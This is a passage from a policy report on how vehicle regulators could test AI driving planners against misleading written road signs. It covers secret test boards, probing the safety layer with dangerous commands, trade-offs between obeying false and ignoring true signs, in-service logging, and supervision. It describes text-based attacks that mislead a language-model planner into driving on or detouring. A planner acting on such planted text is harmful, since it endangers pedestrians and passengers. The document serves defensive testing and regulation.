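The authority can publish the kinds of sign, the languages, the range of letter sizes and distances, and the scoring, and withhold only the individual boards. Makers may object that secret tests are unfair, but learner drivers take a comparable test, because they know the rules of the road but not the examiner's route. After a failure, the maker should see the recording and be able to challenge the result. If most human drivers would also have obeyed the board, the technical service should remove that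 board from the score.

Secret test signs can also leak. The technical service can limit the damage by using each sign for only a short time and adding new ones to every test, which also lets it compare results on old and new signs. A planner that fails on 1% of the old signs and 9% of similar new ones has probably learned the old ones, through a leak or earlier tests. The published report should give failure rates by kind of sign without reproducing the signs that caused failures, because an attacker could copy them.

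Some of the boards should come from testers who know how the defence works. The maker should also have to register every official attempt, so that a lucky pass does not hide earlier failures.

### Assuming that every sign works

No test can cover every sentence someone might write on a sign, so the technical service can instead assume that a sign has fully misled the planner and test whether the safety layer stops the resulting commands. Engineers disconnect the planner and send the layer dangerous commands directly, such as to drive into an occupied crossing or towards a parked lorry. They do this first in a simulator and then on a track with dummy pedestrians, and count how many commands the layer lets through.

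The calculation is simple because a sign cannot mislead the planner more than 100% of the time:

rate of dangerous movements ≤ share of dangerous commands that the layer lets through

If the layer stops all 300 independent dangerous commands in a test, the technical service can be fairly confident that the layer misses fewer than about 1% of commands like those tested. That limit holds whatever words are on the board. The test also gives an attacker nothing useful, because nobody has to search for wording that works.

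The limit holds only if the sign does not affect the layer itself. A layer that relies on the planner's description of the scene could miss the same pedestrian. The technical service should therefore repeat some runs with misleading signs in view and check that the layer performs the same.

For signs that tell a car to go, this is the most valuable item in the file. It is much less useful for false stops and detours, so an authority can't accept it in place of the paired tests.

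### Measuring both errors

A planner can obey false text or ignore true text. GPT-5's results in the tests by Chang's team suggest that a maker can reduce either error by accepting more of the other.

The invented scorecard below shows how the trade-off could appear in an approval test. A maker has retrained its planner to be less likely to act on written boards, and the technical service runs 200 scenes of each kind before and after the change.

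| Error | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys a false "proceed" board | 24 of 200 (12%) | 2 of 200 (1%) |
| Ignores a true "proceed" board | 10 of 200 (5%) | 90 of 200 (45%) |
| Obeys a false closure board | 120 of 200 (60%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Ignores a true closure board | 4 of 200 (2%) | 50 of 200 (25%) |

The maker could truthfully report that its planner now obeys 10.5% of false boards, down from 36%. But the planner also ignores 35% of true boards, up from 3.5%, and total errors have risen from 158 to 182.

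The total is also a poor guide because the errors do different amounts of harm. The change is probably worthwhile for "proceed" boards, because a car that obeys a false one may hit somebody, while a car that ignores a true one waits too long. The change is bad for closure boards, because the car now drives past a quarter of genuine closures. True closures are also far more common than false ones. If a fleet meets 1,000 true closure boards for every false one, the change raises its expected errors from about 21 to about 250.

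An authority that saw these results could ask the maker to apply the new scepticism only to boards that permit a movement, and not to boards that forbid one. The car would then obey many false closures, so the maker would have to limit the harm in other ways, for example by having a remote operator confirm long detours.

The scorecard also needs to record whether the car finishes its journey. Smirnova and colleagues count a drive as a success only if the planner obeys the sign and reaches the destination, so a car cannot pass by stopping at everything. Standard planners succeeded in 2.9% to 9.0% of drives, but they had no explicit access to traffic rules, so these figures are little evidence of how planners that can read would perform. The benchmark also omits signs with conditions such as times of day, which language models are supposed to help with. An authority could use the benchmark's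 scoring method but would need to create its own test scenes.

The UN relies more on safety cases than on pass marks. This avoids setting a number before anyone knows what is achievable, and rewarding makers for just reaching it. The scorecard fits this approach because it specifies what the maker measures and leaves the limits to the safety case. The maker would propose and justify a limit for each error. The authority could refuse approval if the maker missed its own limit or gave no good reason for choosing it, and after a few approvals it could compare makers.

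### What human drivers can settle

False signs fool people too. Ma and colleagues concluded from their user study that people recognise traffic signs mainly by their text. A maker could apply the UN rules' comparison with a careful driver by reporting both errors for human drivers who see the same four versions of each scene. If 70% of the drivers turned back at a false closure, the planner should not be penalised for turning back there.

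The comparison does not justify every failure. The maker has to report results for each kind of board, because a planner with a low average failure rate may still obey crude boards.

Another objection is that tampering with signs is already illegal. California bans unofficial signs that imitate traffic signs or attempt to direct traffic, and in England and Wales, putting something dangerous on or over a road carries up to seven years in prison. These laws probably deter some people, and they let the police act against someone who puts up a false sign.

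Criminal laws against placing misleading text work mostly after the event, and only if someone finds the culprit. They also do nothing about text that misleads a planner by accident, such as an advertisement or a forgotten closure board. Hacking a car is also a crime, yet UN Regulation No. 155 still requires manufacturers to protect against it.

### Keeping the evidence current after approval

An investigator can't determine whether a sign was to blame if nobody recorded it. UN News reports that vehicles under the new UN regulation will need a data storage system for safety-relevant data. UN Regulation No. 155 separately requires makers to log data and provide "data forensic capability" for analysing cyberattacks. Neither requirement clearly covers the text on a sign.

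The car should save the camera images from the seconds before a safety event, along with its planned path and software version. The text the software extracted from the images is not enough, because it may be wrong. Safety events must include unexplained stops and unusual detours, which can happen without a crash. Stored street images raise privacy concerns, so the car should keep only short clips, to be released only for an investigation. The technical service can test this recording by staging a stop in front of a board with text on it and asking an outside analyst to work out what happened from the record.

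Reports on cars in service are hard to interpret unless you know how far the cars have driven. Consumer Reports wants makers to report the distance driven with the system on, and whether a remote operator was involved in an incident. RDW now requires monthly reports on FSD Supervised instead of the usual annual ones. It says nearly 40,000 cars have driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands since the approval without any relevant incidents.

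Even that distance may provide little evidence about how the cars handle false signs. Suppose a car meets a misleading board once every million kilometres. The fleet would have met 24, and no failures in 24 encounters would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 12%. A maker can provide better evidence by searching its recordings for boards that conflicted with the map and reporting how the cars responded.

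Updates need new evidence too. Under UN recommendations on AI in vehicles, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, software updates should not significantly change certified functions without renewed certification. Gouweleeuw and Mostert write that RDW's work after approval includes assessing how updates affect Article 39 exemptions.

The amount of retesting can depend on what has changed. A new planner or vision encoder needs the full set of paired tests with new signs. A change to the safety layer needs the test with dangerous commands, and a new music app needs neither. Cars that drive into closed lanes should not have to wait weeks for a fix, so the authority could let the maker release an urgent repair after a short test and require the full results within a month.

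### With and without a supervising driver

RDW stresses in its April announcement that a car with FSD Supervised is not self-driving and that the driver stays responsible. Because the driver can correct a false detour or an unnecessary stop, an authority can accept higher rates of those errors in a supervised car.

The authority should be much less lenient about signs that make a car continue into danger, because the driver may have under two seconds to react. Studies of other attacks give mixed evidence on how often drivers would notice. In *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020), 100 people viewed images online of misleading patches on a road surface, and most did not treat the patches as a reason to take over. In *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023), 30 people sat in a parked car and saw a picture of a different kind of patch, and 80% said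 they would take over.

The difference probably depends on how strange the object looks. A written board looks ordinary, so drivers may treat it more like the dirty road. The people in both studies were also answering questions instead of driving, and none of them had spent months watching the system get things right. According to ETSC, US investigators linked overreliance on driver assistance to two fatal crashes. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, also warns against underestimating what supervision demands of people. An authority should count the driver as a safeguard only if the maker has measured how often and how quickly drivers catch this kind of mistake.

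For a driverless car, the authority should require evidence on all eight items, with strict limits on both errors. Ignoring a true board matters more when nobody inside can correct the mistake. Makers have hoped to rely on remote operators for unusual instructions, but a change request summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would make the system itself responsible for responding to road-safety agents as well as detecting them. It would also delete two examples of remote intervention from the UN guidance while a separate discussion continues. If the UN accepts the change, a maker could no longer cite those examples when its car ignores a police officer's written sign.

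A maker that uses remote operators should have to show how those operators check whether a board is genuine. It should also show how many cars each operator can help at once, because one false board on a busy road could produce dozens of calls.

### Cost and timing

Extra tests burden small makers most, because these makers spread the cost over fewer cars. The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla’s FSD Supervised* (2026) reports that the Dutch approval already involved more than 400 compliance requirements.

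The sign tests would require 1,200 runs, one for each of four versions of 300 scenes. At five minutes per run, they would take 100 hours on a track, or about 3% of the time RDW spent testing Tesla's system, and a simulator could handle most of them. Building the scenes and proving that the simulator draws text properly would cost more than the runs themselves. A technical service, or the national laboratory proposed in *Embodied AI*, could spread that cost by keeping one library of scenes for all makers.

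Makers that buy the same planner could also share its supplier's results. Each would still have to test its own cameras and safety layer, because one car may read a board at 30 metres that another can read only at 15. Exempting small makers altogether would be a mistake, since each of their cars is no less dangerous to a pedestrian than a larger maker's.

The unfinished UN guidance could name false written signs as an example of a foreseeable hazard, but new duties would require amending the regulation itself. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the working group expects to deliver intermediate drafts by January 2028 and final drafts by January 2029.

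XPENG plans to deliver its second-generation VLA in Europe before then, so the authority handling the approval will have to use the powers it already has. It can ask for the sign tests under Article 39 if XPENG needs an exemption to which they are relevant, or write them into its own criteria for Regulation No. 155. Lujan Tutusaus and Hidalgo (2026), in *Towards AI-Driven Automated Driving Systems*, argue for a single global approach to approving AI in cars. Separate national tests would be wasteful, but an authority that changes its Regulation No. 155 criteria has to share them with the others, so one country's test could become the draft of a common one.
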